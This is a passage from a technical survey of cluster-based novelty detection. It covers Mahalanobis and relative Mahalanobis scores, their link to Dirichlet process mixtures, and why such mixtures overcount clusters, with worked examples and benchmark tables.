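Lee and colleagues introduced the score in 2018. It needs no clustering algorithm, because each class that the network learned to recognise serves as a cluster. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the training data through the network and record each item's embedding, most often from the layer just before the classification layer.
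2. Compute the centroid of each class.
3. Subtract from each embedding the centroid of its own class, and estimate a single covariance matrix from all these differences.
4. For a new item, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every centroid. The smallest is the novelty score.

All classes share one covariance matrix because a single class may have too few items to estimate its own.

The 2018 version computed such a score at several layers and took a weighted sum. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) explains that choosing the best weights requires examples of out-of-distribution items, and that a detector tuned on one set of examples may generalise poorly to others. Later work mostly uses a single layer, so there are no weights to choose.

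### Subtracting what all classes share

Ren and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score works well when the novel items are very different from the training data, such as house numbers for a network trained on animals and vehicles, but often fails when the novel items are similar to the training data. To find out why, they split the distance into independent directions. Their network was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the novel images came from CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten other classes. The novel images were farther from the training data than ordinary images were in only the 120 directions with the most variance. The remaining directions added about the same amount to every image's distance, and random variation in that amount hid the difference.

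Their correction subtracts a second distance, which ignores the classes. Let *D*ₖ be the Mahalanobis distance to the centroid of class *k*, and *D*₀ the distance to the mean of all the training data, measured with the overall covariance matrix. Then

relative score = *D*₀² − (smallest *D*ₖ²)

Low values indicate novelty, though Ren and colleagues define the score with the opposite sign. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the overall variance equals the variance within a class, so both distances contain the same term and it cancels.

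Suppose we add 767 features to the small example, all with a standard deviation of 1 and the same distribution in both clusters. If novel items measure 5 on the original feature and follow that shared distribution on the rest, the plain score has an AUROC of about 67%. The relative score removes the effect of the added features and brings the AUROC back to almost exactly 100%. Ren and colleagues ran a similar simulation and got 83% with the plain score and 100% with the relative score.

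The table shows the AUROCs for some of their results on real data. "Confidence" is the highest class probability that the classifier assigns, a common baseline that needs no clusters. In the first two rows and the last four, the ordinary data come before the "v".

| Test | Network | Plain | Relative | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 v CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
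| CIFAR-10 v CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| DNA sequences | Trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100 v CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, pre-trained only | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
| CIFAR-100 v CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Known v unknown user requests | BERT, pre-trained only | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
| Known v unknown user requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

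The correction helps most when the network has not been trained on the known classes. BERT, a language model, had learned from general text, so its embeddings contained many features unrelated to the type of request. Fine-tuning on the known classes seems to remove most of these features, and the plain score then did slightly better than the relative one in both fine-tuned tests in the table. An exception was a BERT model pre-trained on DNA, which even after fine-tuning reached only 55.9% with the plain score, against 72.0% with the relative one.

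The plain score can also get worse as the classifier improves. On the DNA data, its AUROC fell from 66% to 53% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the classifier's accuracy on test data rose from 82% to 86%. The relative score's AUROC rose along with the accuracy.

The cancellation has a drawback that may not show up in these benchmarks. An item could be at 0 on the original feature of the small example but 20 standard deviations from the mean on one of the added features. That deviation adds 400 to its plain score, but its relative score is 0.64, the same as for an item at the exact centre of A, because the 400 appears in both distances. The plain score is therefore worth keeping as well if there is concern about faults that affect every class alike, such as a damaged sensor.

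### The relative score as a Dirichlet process

Subtracting *D*₀² amounts to comparing each class with a background distribution that covers all the data. The rule for starting a new cluster in a Dirichlet process mixture is nearly the same comparison, with the new cluster's density as the background. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) works out how close the two are.

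They write the log-odds that an item belongs to a known cluster as a score minus a threshold. The threshold is ln(α/*N̄*), where *N̄* is the average cluster size, so the concentration parameter only moves the cut-off and never changes the ranking of items. The score is

ln Σₖ (*N*ₖ/*N̄*) × *p*ₖ(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)

where *N*ₖ is the size of cluster *k*, *p*ₖ its predictive density and *p*₀ that of a new cluster. If every density is normal and the clusters share a covariance matrix, each ratio depends on the difference between two squared Mahalanobis distances. The score is then approximately

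½ × (relative score + *c*)

The constant *c* is the log determinant of the overall covariance matrix minus the log determinant of the within-cluster covariance matrix. With one feature, this is the log of the ratio of the overall variance to the within-cluster variance, which in the small example is ln 25, or 3.22.

The item at 5 has a relative score of 0.04 − 25 = −24.96, and an ordinary item at 1 has a relative score of 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. The table compares the approximation with the exact Dirichlet process score, with the same settings as before (α = 1 and a new-cluster density with mean 4 and standard deviation 5).

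| Item | Relative score | ½ × (relative score + 3.22) | Dirichlet process score | Probability of a known cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.64 | 1.29 | 1.47 | 0.995 |
| 3.5 | −12.24 | −4.51 | −4.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −24.96 | −10.87 | −10.18 | 0.002 |

The small gaps between the third and fourth columns have two causes. For the items at 1 and 3.5, the gap is ln(60/50) = 0.18, because the Dirichlet process gives A more weight for being larger than average. At 5 the gap is ln 2 = 0.69, because two clusters fit equally well there and the Dirichlet process adds up the evidence for all clusters, while the relative score uses only the nearest one.

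With *K* clusters of equal size, the second kind of gap can be as large as ln *K*, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes. Linderman and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the two scores differ by at most ln *K* plus an arbitrarily small amount. They regard the remaining difference as an advantage of the Bayesian score, because choosing a single cluster is arbitrary when several fit about equally well.

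The proof requires the following:

- The clusters have equal sizes, a common covariance matrix and no heavy tails.
- Their means come from a normal distribution with the overall mean and covariance of the data.
- Each cluster has many members.
- The variance inside a cluster is a small fraction of the overall variance in every direction.

The last condition holds in the small example, where the fraction is 1/25, but it can't hold for a network with more features than classes. Linderman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 embeddings have 512 features and ten classes. Ten centroids can differ in at most nine directions, so all the variance in the other 503 is within classes.

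The scores still agree in practice because, in their CIFAR experiments, Linderman and colleagues set the prior covariance of the cluster means to the covariance of the class centroids instead of the overall covariance. With this choice, the new-cluster density matches the background distribution for any within-cluster variance. The base distribution in the small example is set the same way, so the variance of its new-cluster density equals the overall variance of 25.

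### Where to put the cut-off

The link also shows why zero is a poor cut-off for the relative score. The ordinary item at 1 scores below zero, although it is only one standard deviation from A's centre. The table gives the small example's false-alarm rate at three cut-offs.

| Flag an item if its relative score is below | Reason for the cut-off | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The two squared distances are equal | 34% |
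| −3.2 | The nearest cluster and the background have equal density | 4% |
| −11.4 near A, −10.6 near B | A new cluster is more probable than a known one, with α = 1 | 0.05% |

Adding the constant 3.22 makes zero the point where the two densities are equal. The cluster sizes and α account for the rest of the shift. None of this affects the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, but it matters when choosing a threshold for flagging items. On real embeddings, a threshold calibrated on held-out ordinary items is safer than one derived from α, because it doesn't rely on the densities being right.

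### Giving each class its own covariance

Treating the relative score as a Bayesian model makes it easier to relax assumptions such as all classes having the same covariance matrix. Linderman and colleagues compared the matrices of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs, and found that they differed more than sampling variation would explain.

They call the model with a shared covariance matrix "tied" and propose three alternatives in which each class has its own covariance, but a prior pulls it towards the average.

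In the **full** model, each class has its own complete covariance matrix. The estimate is roughly a weighted average of the shared matrix and the one calculated from the class's own items. For example, if the shared variance of a feature is 1, the variance among a class's 40 items is 3, and the prior counts as much as 40 items, the estimate is 2. The software estimates the strength of the prior from the data. A very strong prior gives the tied model, while a very weak one means each class is estimated separately.

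The **diagonal** model has a separate variance for each feature in each class, but it leaves out correlations between features within a class. Its prior can be stronger for some features than for others.

The **coupled diagonal** model adds one scale factor per class, which raises or lowers all of that class's variances together. Linderman and colleagues added the factor because they noticed that a class with an unusually large variance in one feature tends to have large variances in most others.

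The models differ enormously in how many covariance numbers they have to estimate. The table gives the totals for ImageNet-1K embeddings with 768 features.

| Model | Numbers for each class | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | None of its own | 295,296 |
| Full | 295,296 | About 295 million |
| Diagonal | 768 | 768,000 |
| Coupled diagonal | 769 | 769,000 |

On simulated data with two features and ten clusters of 20 items each, the full model clearly beat the relative score when the clusters had very different shapes. Giving each class its own covariance matrix without a prior worked well only when each class had many items.

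### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a public benchmark that pairs each training dataset with fixed sets of novel images. The "near" sets resemble the training data and the "far" sets don't. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. Linderman and colleagues report these average AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
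|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.36% | 91.80% | 80.33% | 78.88% | 75.80% | 86.30% |
| Mahalanobis | 85.41% | 90.15% | 58.86% | 69.29% | 78.97% | 92.57% |
| Relative | 89.83% | 92.42% | 80.17% | 82.97% | 80.03% | 92.59% |
| Tied | 89.83% | 92.42% | 80.17% | 82.98% | 79.28% | 92.70% |
| Full | 90.63% | 93.50% | 79.22% | 81.20% | 70.66% | 86.31% |
| Diagonal | 89.14% | 90.86% | 79.22% | 82.88% | 80.60% | 90.85% |
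| Coupled diagonal | 88.30% | 90.70% | 78.05% | 79.29% | 80.98% | 90.72% |

The tied model and the relative score give practically identical results on both CIFAR datasets. They differ slightly on ImageNet, where Linderman and colleagues used the overall covariance for the prior because it gave better results. The largest improvement in the table, 21 points on near CIFAR-100, comes from replacing the plain Mahalanobis score with the relative one.

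The full model leads on CIFAR-10 but falls nine points behind the relative score on near ImageNet. Linderman and colleagues suspected overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the full model estimates 131,328 covariance values from each class's 5,000 training images. On ImageNet, it estimates more than twice as many from only about 1,300 images per class. When they reduced the ImageNet embeddings to fewer features, the full model did as well with 128 as with 768, while the diagonal models benefited from the extra features.

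The number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, fewer than its 512 features, yet the full model lost only about one point there. Linderman and colleagues also suspected the form of the prior, which has a single strength for the whole matrix and may be poorly suited to high-dimensional data.

The coupled model has the best result on near ImageNet, 80.98%, but there are several reasons not to make much of its lead of 0.95 points over the relative score:

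- It depends on how they prepared the embeddings. The figures in the table come from embeddings that they rescaled and rotated so that features were uncorrelated inside an average class. On the raw embeddings, the coupled model scored 79.48% and the relative score 79.98%.
- The lead comes almost entirely from one of the two near datasets, SSB-Hard. On the other, NINCO, it is only 0.2 points.
- On the far ImageNet sets, the coupled model is 1.9 points worse than the relative score.
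- It assigns only 76.5% of ordinary test images to the right class, compared with 80.4% for the relative score. A user could leave that job to the original classifier, but the lower accuracy suggests that the model describes the known classes less well.

The same preparation made the confidence baseline look worse than it is. On raw ImageNet embeddings, a version of the baseline that divides the classifier's outputs by 1,000 before turning them into probabilities matched the relative score on the near sets, at 79.98%, without using clusters. On the far sets, the relative score was slightly higher, at 92.5% to 92.0%.

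The CIFAR results are averages over three training runs. On near CIFAR-10, the full model's lead of 0.8 points is about three times the standard deviation between runs, so it is probably real. The ImageNet results come from a single network.

These experiments test only part of what a Dirichlet process can do. The clusters were the labelled training classes, so the model did not have to find them. It scored each test image separately and never added a cluster, even when it scored thousands of images from the same unknown class. Linderman and colleagues mention discovering new classes as a possible extension.

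### When embeddings differ in length

The shared-covariance assumption can also fail because the embeddings vary too much in length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, noticed that the Mahalanobis score works far better with some networks than with others of similar quality. On NINCO, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the score missed 31% of novel images when used with a Vision Transformer that has 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and 58% when used with SwinV2-B, which has 87.1% accuracy.

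If the embeddings in a class followed a normal distribution with about 1,000 features, they would all have nearly the same length. In SwinV2-B, lengths varied widely both within and between classes. Longer embeddings got higher novelty scores whether or not the images were novel. Many novel images had short embeddings, so the detector missed them. Single-colour images, such as plain black ones, activate the network only weakly, so they can go undetected for the same reason. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the embeddings of novel images and got worse when they shortened them.

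To fix this, they divide every embedding by its length before computing centroids, covariance and distances, which keeps its direction and discards its size. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). A measure of how much the classes' variances differ from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B and stayed at 0.05 in the Vision Transformer that already worked well.

Müller and Hein tested the change on 44 ImageNet networks and report that it consistently improved detection. With the best network, the share of NINCO images missed fell to 18.4%, which they describe as a record.

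Normalising makes sense only if direction carries the information about class. In the small example, it would make 5 and 10 indistinguishable, because dividing each by its own length gives 1.

The coupled diagonal model has a scale factor for each class, which allows for some classes being more spread out than others but can't correct for differences in length between items of the same class. Normalising handles both and needs no extra parameters. Müller and Hein also note that attempts to fit more flexible Gaussian mixtures to existing ImageNet networks have so far been unsuccessful, which is consistent with the full model's poor result.

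### Nearest neighbours instead of clusters

Dropping the clusters also avoids assumptions about the shape of a class. In 2022, Sun and colleagues proposed normalising the embeddings to the same length, then scoring an item by the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the training embeddings. In the small example, with *k* = 5 and no normalising, an item at 5 would score about 3.3 and an item at 0 about 0.1.

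For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two items is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the method looks for training items in a similar direction. It works for clusters of any shape, but it has to store every training item, which for ImageNet with 768 features means nearly a billion numbers. The Mahalanobis score needs about a million, for the centroids and the shared matrix.

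Müller and Hein report that their normalised Mahalanobis score outperforms angle-based detectors, including nearest-neighbour search. If so, a shared covariance matrix describes the features well enough once they are scaled to the same length, and the extra storage that nearest-neighbour search needs does not improve detection on these benchmarks.

### Clustering activations in several layers

The methods so far use one layer and take their clusters from class labels. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, cluster the activations (the outputs of a layer's units) in several layers without using labels. Their main aim is to explain what a network is doing, but they also use the clusters to detect novel inputs:

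1. In each chosen layer, summarise an item's activations by six numbers: the maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and length.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these summaries of the training items. For each cluster, set a minimum density that most of its members exceed.
3. Record which cluster each training item belongs to in each layer. The sequence, such as 2 → 5 → 1, is the item's path.
4. Find the path of a new item. If its density in some layer is below the minimum, put −1 in the path there.
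5. Flag the item if too few training items followed the same path.

An item can therefore look normal in every layer and still count as novel because the combination is rare.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested the method on networks trained on CelebA (faces), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The table shows the AUROC averaged over seven sets of outliers. ODIN refines the confidence score, and deep *k*-nearest neighbours looks up similar training items in each layer.

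| Ordinary data | Confidence | Deep *k*-nearest neighbours | ODIN | Cluster paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 85% | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| House numbers | 96% | 95% | 89% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 79% | 73% | 97% |

These numbers are impressive, especially on CIFAR-10, but the comparison doesn't include a Mahalanobis score, so it doesn't show that cluster paths beat one. We also can't compare these numbers with the OpenOOD results. The confidence score reached 92% on OpenOOD's far sets for CIFAR-10 and only 72% here, so the networks or the outliers must be quite different.

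The choice of outliers also helped. Two of the seven outlier sets are random noise. A third set comes from the same collection of random images that Kroeger and Bindschaedler used to choose the number of clusters. A fourth, STL-10, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so a detector that flags its images is mostly responding to a different style of photograph.

A rare path could be a weaker sign of novelty with larger datasets, because many ordinary images may follow rare paths too. In an ImageNet network, Kroeger and Bindschaedler found 28,712 different paths through four layers, and the 1,000 most common covered only 47% of the images. They used that network to study explanations and tested novelty detection only on the three smaller datasets.

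Activations may also have no clusters to find. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied DeepRx, a neural network that decodes radio signals. They grouped its activations with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters in dense regions and leaves other items unassigned. When they adjusted it to leave few items unassigned, nearly everything fell into one cluster. In a plot, the activations formed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio.

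They still used the clusters to detect novelty by treating any unassigned signal as novel. The novel signals came from a simulated radio channel with much longer echoes than those in training. The original method wrongly assigned 15.6% of them to a cluster. Tuononen and colleagues' version, which compares the whole distribution of activations instead of the averages, wrongly assigned only two signals. However, it left 21.0% of ordinary test signals unassigned, compared with 8.2% for the original.

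Much of the improvement may therefore come from a stricter threshold. Tuononen and colleagues don't report an AUROC, but we can estimate one by averaging the share of novel signals caught and the share of ordinary signals accepted. The estimate is about 88% for the original method and 89% to 90% for the new one. They tested only one kind of novel signal and say more scenarios need testing.

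## Do the added clusters correspond to real groups?

A Dirichlet process mixture can add a cluster when the data contain no new group, for two reasons. If the concentration parameter α is fixed, the model tends to split a few items off a real group, however much data it has. If the groups don't have the shape the model assumes, it needs several clusters to describe each one.

### Extra clusters in data from one bell curve

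*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) studies perhaps the easiest possible case, in which all the data come from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's clusters are also normal with a standard deviation of 1, their means have a standard normal base distribution, and α is 1. As data accumulate, the probability of a single cluster falls to zero, when ideally it would approach 100%.

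Miller and Harrison's *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) extends the result to any true number of groups, to the Pitman–Yor process, and to many other cluster shapes, including normal clusters with several features. The general theorem is weaker because it shows only that the probability of the true number does not approach 100%, not that it falls to zero.

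Biologists have used such models to estimate how many populations a set of genetic samples comes from. They have applied one program that does this, STRUCTURAMA, to species including avocados and geckos. Officials may rely on such studies when they decide what to conserve.

The reason for the extra clusters is that splitting off one item costs very little. Take a cluster with *N* genuine members and density *p*. The odds that a member at *x* sits in a cluster of its own, rather than with the other *N* − 1, are roughly

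α *p*₀(*x*) / ( (*N* − 1) *p*(*x*) )

where *p*₀ is the density of a new cluster. The ratio *p*₀(*x*)/*p*(*x*) averages exactly 1 over genuine members, because multiplying it by *p* and integrating gives the integral of *p*₀. The odds therefore average α/(*N* − 1) per member, and with *N* members they add up to about α. As the cluster grows, each split becomes less likely, but the number of possible splits grows at the same rate.

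With α = 1 and a large sample, the groupings that split off one item are together about as probable as the grouping that splits off none. In Miller and Harrison's example, the groupings that split off two items add half that probability, those that split off three add a third, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the probability of a single cluster falls to zero.

Cluster A of the small example has only 60 items, and the odds for single-item splits typically add up to about 0.25. More data make the problem worse, because items far out in the tail contribute most to the sum and a small sample seldom contains any. With 6,000 items, the total would be about 0.4.

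Miller and Harrison stress that the main cause is the cluster sizes the prior favors, not the logarithmic growth in the expected number of clusters. If 100 items form two clusters, the prior probability of sizes *a* and 100 − *a* is proportional to 1/(*a*(100 − *a*)). The smaller cluster then has a single member 20% of the time and at most five members 45% of the time. When they fitted the model to simulated data from four normally distributed groups, a typical result had four large clusters and two tiny ones.

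Tiny clusters hardly change the density. In many cases, a Dirichlet process mixture's estimate of the density converges to the truth at close to the best possible rate. A detector that flags items in low-density regions can therefore ignore tiny clusters, but one that raises an alarm whenever a cluster appears can't. Miller and Harrison see the problem as a misuse of the model to count clusters, not a defect in the model. Many users delete the tiny clusters, but when Miller and Harrison wrote, it was not known whether this recovers the true number.

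### Learning α from the data

In practice, most users give α a prior and let the data determine it. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, prove that this can make the probability of the true number approach 100%. If the number of clusters stays the same while data accumulate, the estimate of α falls roughly in proportion to 1/log *n*. The probability of an extra cluster is proportional to α, so it can fall too. Their main theorem has three conditions:

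- The model has the shape of the groups exactly right, and that shape covers a limited range, like a uniform distribution or a bell curve with its tails cut off.
- The groups don't overlap at all.
- The prior on α behaves like a power of α near zero and falls off fast enough for large values. A gamma distribution with a high enough rate qualifies.

Under the same conditions on the groups, a fixed α still fails, so the prior on α makes the difference.

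The theorem doesn't cover normal distributions (bell curves), whose tails never end. For these, Ascolani and colleagues prove consistency only in an artificial case where every measurement is identical. In Miller and Harrison's example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also grows logarithmically, which might cancel the fall in α. That fall is slow anyway. By Tsiligkaridis and Forsythe's formula, if no third cluster appears, α in the small example is 0.36 after 100 items and still 0.13 after a million.

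Simulations suggest that a prior on α often isn't enough to keep a Dirichlet process mixture from overestimating the number of components. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) reports tests on 50 artificial datasets, each with four true components. With 500 items, the Dirichlet process mixture with a prior on α overestimated the number more than the other models compared. It still tended to overestimate with 10,000 items.

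### A finite mixture of unknown size

The other repair is to assume a finite number of components and put a prior on that number. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) shows that such a model has its own restaurant rule, so the sampling methods for Dirichlet processes also work for it. In the version used for the paper's simulations, a known cluster with *N* members has a weight of *N* + 1 instead of *N*. The weight of a new cluster depends on the prior for the number of components and shrinks as data accumulate, whereas in a Dirichlet process it is constant.

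Their settings use a geometric prior in which each additional component is 0.9 times as likely as the one before. With these settings, the weight of a third cluster in the small example is about 0.055, compared with 1 in the Dirichlet process. With 10,000 items, the weight would be about 0.0005. The table shows the probability that one more item starts a new cluster, using the same densities as before.

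| Known items | New item | Dirichlet process, α = 1 | Finite mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.003 |

The finite mixture is better at counting groups but needs more items to detect a new one. Its prior favours clusters of roughly similar size, so a cluster with one member among 10,000 is very improbable. A second item at 5 raises the probability of a new cluster only to about 10%, but a third raises it to 88%. This model's cluster assignments are therefore unsuitable for a detector that must react to a single item.

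Miller and Harrison compared the two models on up to 1,000 items from three normally distributed groups, placing a prior on α in the Dirichlet process. The Dirichlet process mixture kept producing tiny extra clusters, while the finite mixture settled on three clusters.

Small datasets can leave the number of components very uncertain, even with a finite mixture. For the velocities of 82 galaxies, a standard test dataset, five and six components each had a probability of 19%, and every number from three to nine had at least 6%.

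### Groups with the wrong shape

Both repairs assume that the model describes the shape of each group correctly. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that the finite mixture fails without this assumption. If the true groups differ even slightly from the assumed shape, and enough small components could together approximate them, the probability of any given finite number of components falls to zero as data accumulate. They expect the same of Dirichlet process mixtures but don't prove it. Setting an upper limit on the number of components doesn't help, because the estimate then typically ends up at the limit.

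Suppose cluster A still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but its items follow an exponential distribution, which starts abruptly at −1 and has a long tail to the right. If the model can estimate each cluster's spread, it can describe A better with two bell curves than with one. The first, centred at −0.4, covers the 82% of items below 0.7, and the second, which is wider and centred at 1.7, covers the rest.

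The second curve improves the log-likelihood by at least 0.16 per item. It also adds three parameters (a mean, a spread and a weight), and averaging the likelihood over unknown parameters lowers its log by about ½ ln *n* for each one. The table compares the gain with this reduction for a dataset that contains only this group.

| Items | Gain from splitting | Cost of splitting | Better description |
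|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 4.5 | One cluster |
| 60 | 9.8 | 6.1 | Two clusters |
| 1,000 | 163 | 10.4 | At least two |

The gain from the split grows in proportion to *n*, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so the gain eventually exceeds the penalty. With still more data, the same is true of a third and fourth curve. A minimum cluster size would not prevent the split, because the false cluster contains nearly a fifth of the group.

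Cai and colleagues fitted normal clusters to samples of 50 to 10,000 items. When the data came from one or two normal groups, the estimated number of clusters settled on the true number. When the data came from Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimate kept rising as the sample grew. It also rose when they replaced only 1% of the data from two normal groups with Laplace data.

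The same pattern appeared in gene activity measured in 3,008 mouse brain cells. With 100 cells the model found the accepted number of cell types, but with more cells it found too many, so someone who had stopped at 100 would have thought the model worked.

### The coarsened posterior

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a remedy for when the model is slightly wrong. They infer which parameters would produce data close to the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data as in ordinary Bayesian inference.

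They illustrate the idea with trials that should succeed half the time, but small errors have raised the rate to 51%. With enough trials, ordinary inference rejects the hypothesis of 50%, while the coarsened version, set to allow for errors of about two percentage points, does not. If the rate is 56%, both reject it.

The calculation is simple if relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, defines closeness. To a good approximation, one raises the likelihood to the power

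1 / (1 + *n*/κ)

where κ sets the tolerance and a lower value tolerates larger errors. (Miller and Dunson write α for κ, but it has nothing to do with the concentration parameter.) This has the same effect as reducing the sample size from *n* to *n*/(1 + *n*/κ), which never exceeds κ. However much data arrives, the gain from splitting a lopsided group stops growing.

In a test with two skewed groups, the ordinary method used more and more Gaussian clusters as the data grew, and with 10,000 items many small clusters obscured the two real groups. The coarsened version settled on two clusters.

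The drawbacks are that some uncertainty never goes away and that the user has to choose κ. For novelty detection, a κ low enough to keep a lopsided group whole can also hide a small new class. With κ = 25, the lopsided version of A stays whole because splitting it never gains more than about 4.1, which is less than the penalty of about 4.8. Now suppose that A and B are bell-shaped again and a new class C, centred at 5, makes up 1% of the data. Giving C its own cluster improves the log-likelihood by only about 0.036 per item, or 0.9 in total at this tolerance, so C would never get a cluster, even after thousands of its members had arrived. It would need a κ of about 230, at which the lopsided group would split.

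When the cluster shape fits the data better, κ has less error to account for. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) combines coarsening with clusters that can be skewed, for data from flow cytometry, which measures individual cells.

### Small clusters as outliers

Some methods treat members of the small clusters as outliers. Savitsky (2016), in *Scalable Approximate Bayesian Inference for Outlier Detection under Informative Sampling*, does this for government surveys of businesses, where analysts have little time to find the few submissions with errors. The method groups submissions by industry and flags clusters with few members for checking. A step that merges clusters makes the result less sensitive to the settings.

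A Dirichlet process mixture often splits off genuine members of a group, so a cluster's small size is weak evidence by itself that its points are outliers. In *Bayesian Outlier Detection with Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, Shotwell and Slate (2011) use a Bayes factor to compare a grouping that contains outliers with groupings that contain fewer or none. The Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis explains the data than another, and they use α to set the criterion. Their algorithm finds the most probable grouping without random sampling. They compared the approach with established methods on measurements of yeast gene activity over time.

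For a single item in the small example, the Bayes factor for a separate cluster is *p*₀(*x*)/*p*(*x*). An item at 2.5 has a factor of about 4, which is weak evidence that it doesn't belong to A, because about three in ten samples of 60 members of A contain an item at 2.5 or higher. An item at 5 has a factor of about 53,000. The ratio averages 1 over members of A, so at most about one member in 53,000 can have a factor that large.

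Some clusters in a single fitted mixture may also depend on which items and features went into it. *Unsupervised Outlier Detection using Random Subspace and Subsampling Ensembles* (2024) describes a method that fits many Dirichlet process mixtures, each to a random subsample of the items and a reduced set of features. It scores items by likelihood instead of cluster size, so an unnecessary cluster affects the scores only if it changes the density. One option sets the cut-off from the interquartile range, much as Muñoz and Muruzábal did for self-organising maps.

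### Checking a new cluster

An added cluster is a hypothesis that someone still has to check. If the cluster is tiny, the simplest test is to wait for more data. A real class that makes up 1% of the stream will keep gaining members at that rate, while a few items split off from a known group should become a shrinking share of the data.

A false cluster caused by a lopsided group grows along with the group, so waiting doesn't expose it. A better test is to look for a gap between the new cluster and its neighbours. The two halves of the lopsided group A meet at 0.7, where items are still common, but very few items lie midway between A and a class centred at 5. The test isn't conclusive either way, since a real new class can overlap a known one.

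Refitting the model to random subsets of different sizes can also help. If the number of clusters climbs steadily with subset size, as it did with the mouse cells, the assumed cluster shape is probably wrong. However, a rare class may also appear only in larger subsets, so someone has to look at the new cluster's members to tell a rare class from a wrong shape.

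## Which distribution shifts does cluster-based detection miss?

A detector that scores items one at a time detects a shift only if the shift moves items away from the known clusters. The table shows the results of applying the nearest-centroid rule, with a threshold of 3, to several shifts in the small example. The last column shows how well the original labelling rule (A below 5, B above) works on the same items. Both new classes have a standard deviation of 1.

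| Shift | Affected items that the detector flags | Affected items that the old rule labels correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | Nearly all |
| New class with mean 5 | 95% | None |
| New class with mean 0.5 | 0.6% | None |
| Cluster means move from 0 and 10 to 1 and 9 | 2.3% | Nearly all |
| Mix of A and B goes from 60/40 to 5/95 | 0.27% | Nearly all |
| Labels of A and B swap | 0.27% | Almost none |

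The number of alarms is a poor measure of how much harm a shift causes. Alarms become eight times as common when the means move, even though the labels remain correct. There are no extra alarms when the labels swap, which makes nearly every label wrong.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help with the class at 0.5, because a threshold of 1 would flag 38% of its members but also 32% of ordinary items. A Dirichlet process mixture does no better, since it gives an item at 0.5 only a 0.3% probability of starting a new cluster. The only remedy is to add a measurement in which the new class differs from A.

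The labels stay correct under the changed mix because A and B are far apart. If their means were 0 and 2, the best dividing line would move from 1.2 to −0.5, and the old line would mislabel about 21% of items, compared with 4% for the new one. The change can also matter in itself, for example if B represents readings from an overheating machine. Models with priors that let cluster sizes vary over time adapt to a new mix but don't flag it.

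### What a batch reveals

Among 100 items from the original mix, 60 should come from A, give or take 5. If only 5 do, the mix has almost certainly changed, even though each item looks ordinary on its own.

A two-sample test compares two batches in this way. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single measurement. For every value *x*, it computes the share of each batch at or below *x*, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. When the mix goes from 60/40 to 5/95, 60% of the old items but only 5% of the new ones lie below 5, so the difference is 0.55.

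With *n* items in each batch, a difference above about 1.36 √(2/*n*) is significant at the 5% level. The table shows roughly how large the batches must be for the true difference to reach that cut-off.

| Shift | Largest difference | Items needed in each batch |
|---|---|---|
| Mix goes from 60/40 to 5/95 | 0.55 | 12 |
| Means move to 1 and 9 | 0.23 | 70 |
| New class with mean 5 supplies 1% of items | 0.006 | 106,000 |
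| Labels swap | 0 | No number is enough |

For the rare new class, scoring single items works far better, because the detector will usually flag the first member to arrive.

The class at 0.5 is hard to detect either way. If it supplies a tenth of the items near A, their average rises by 0.05. That rise would reach three standard errors only after 3,600 items near A, even if A's original mean were known exactly. An estimate of that mean from 60 training items has a standard error of 0.13.

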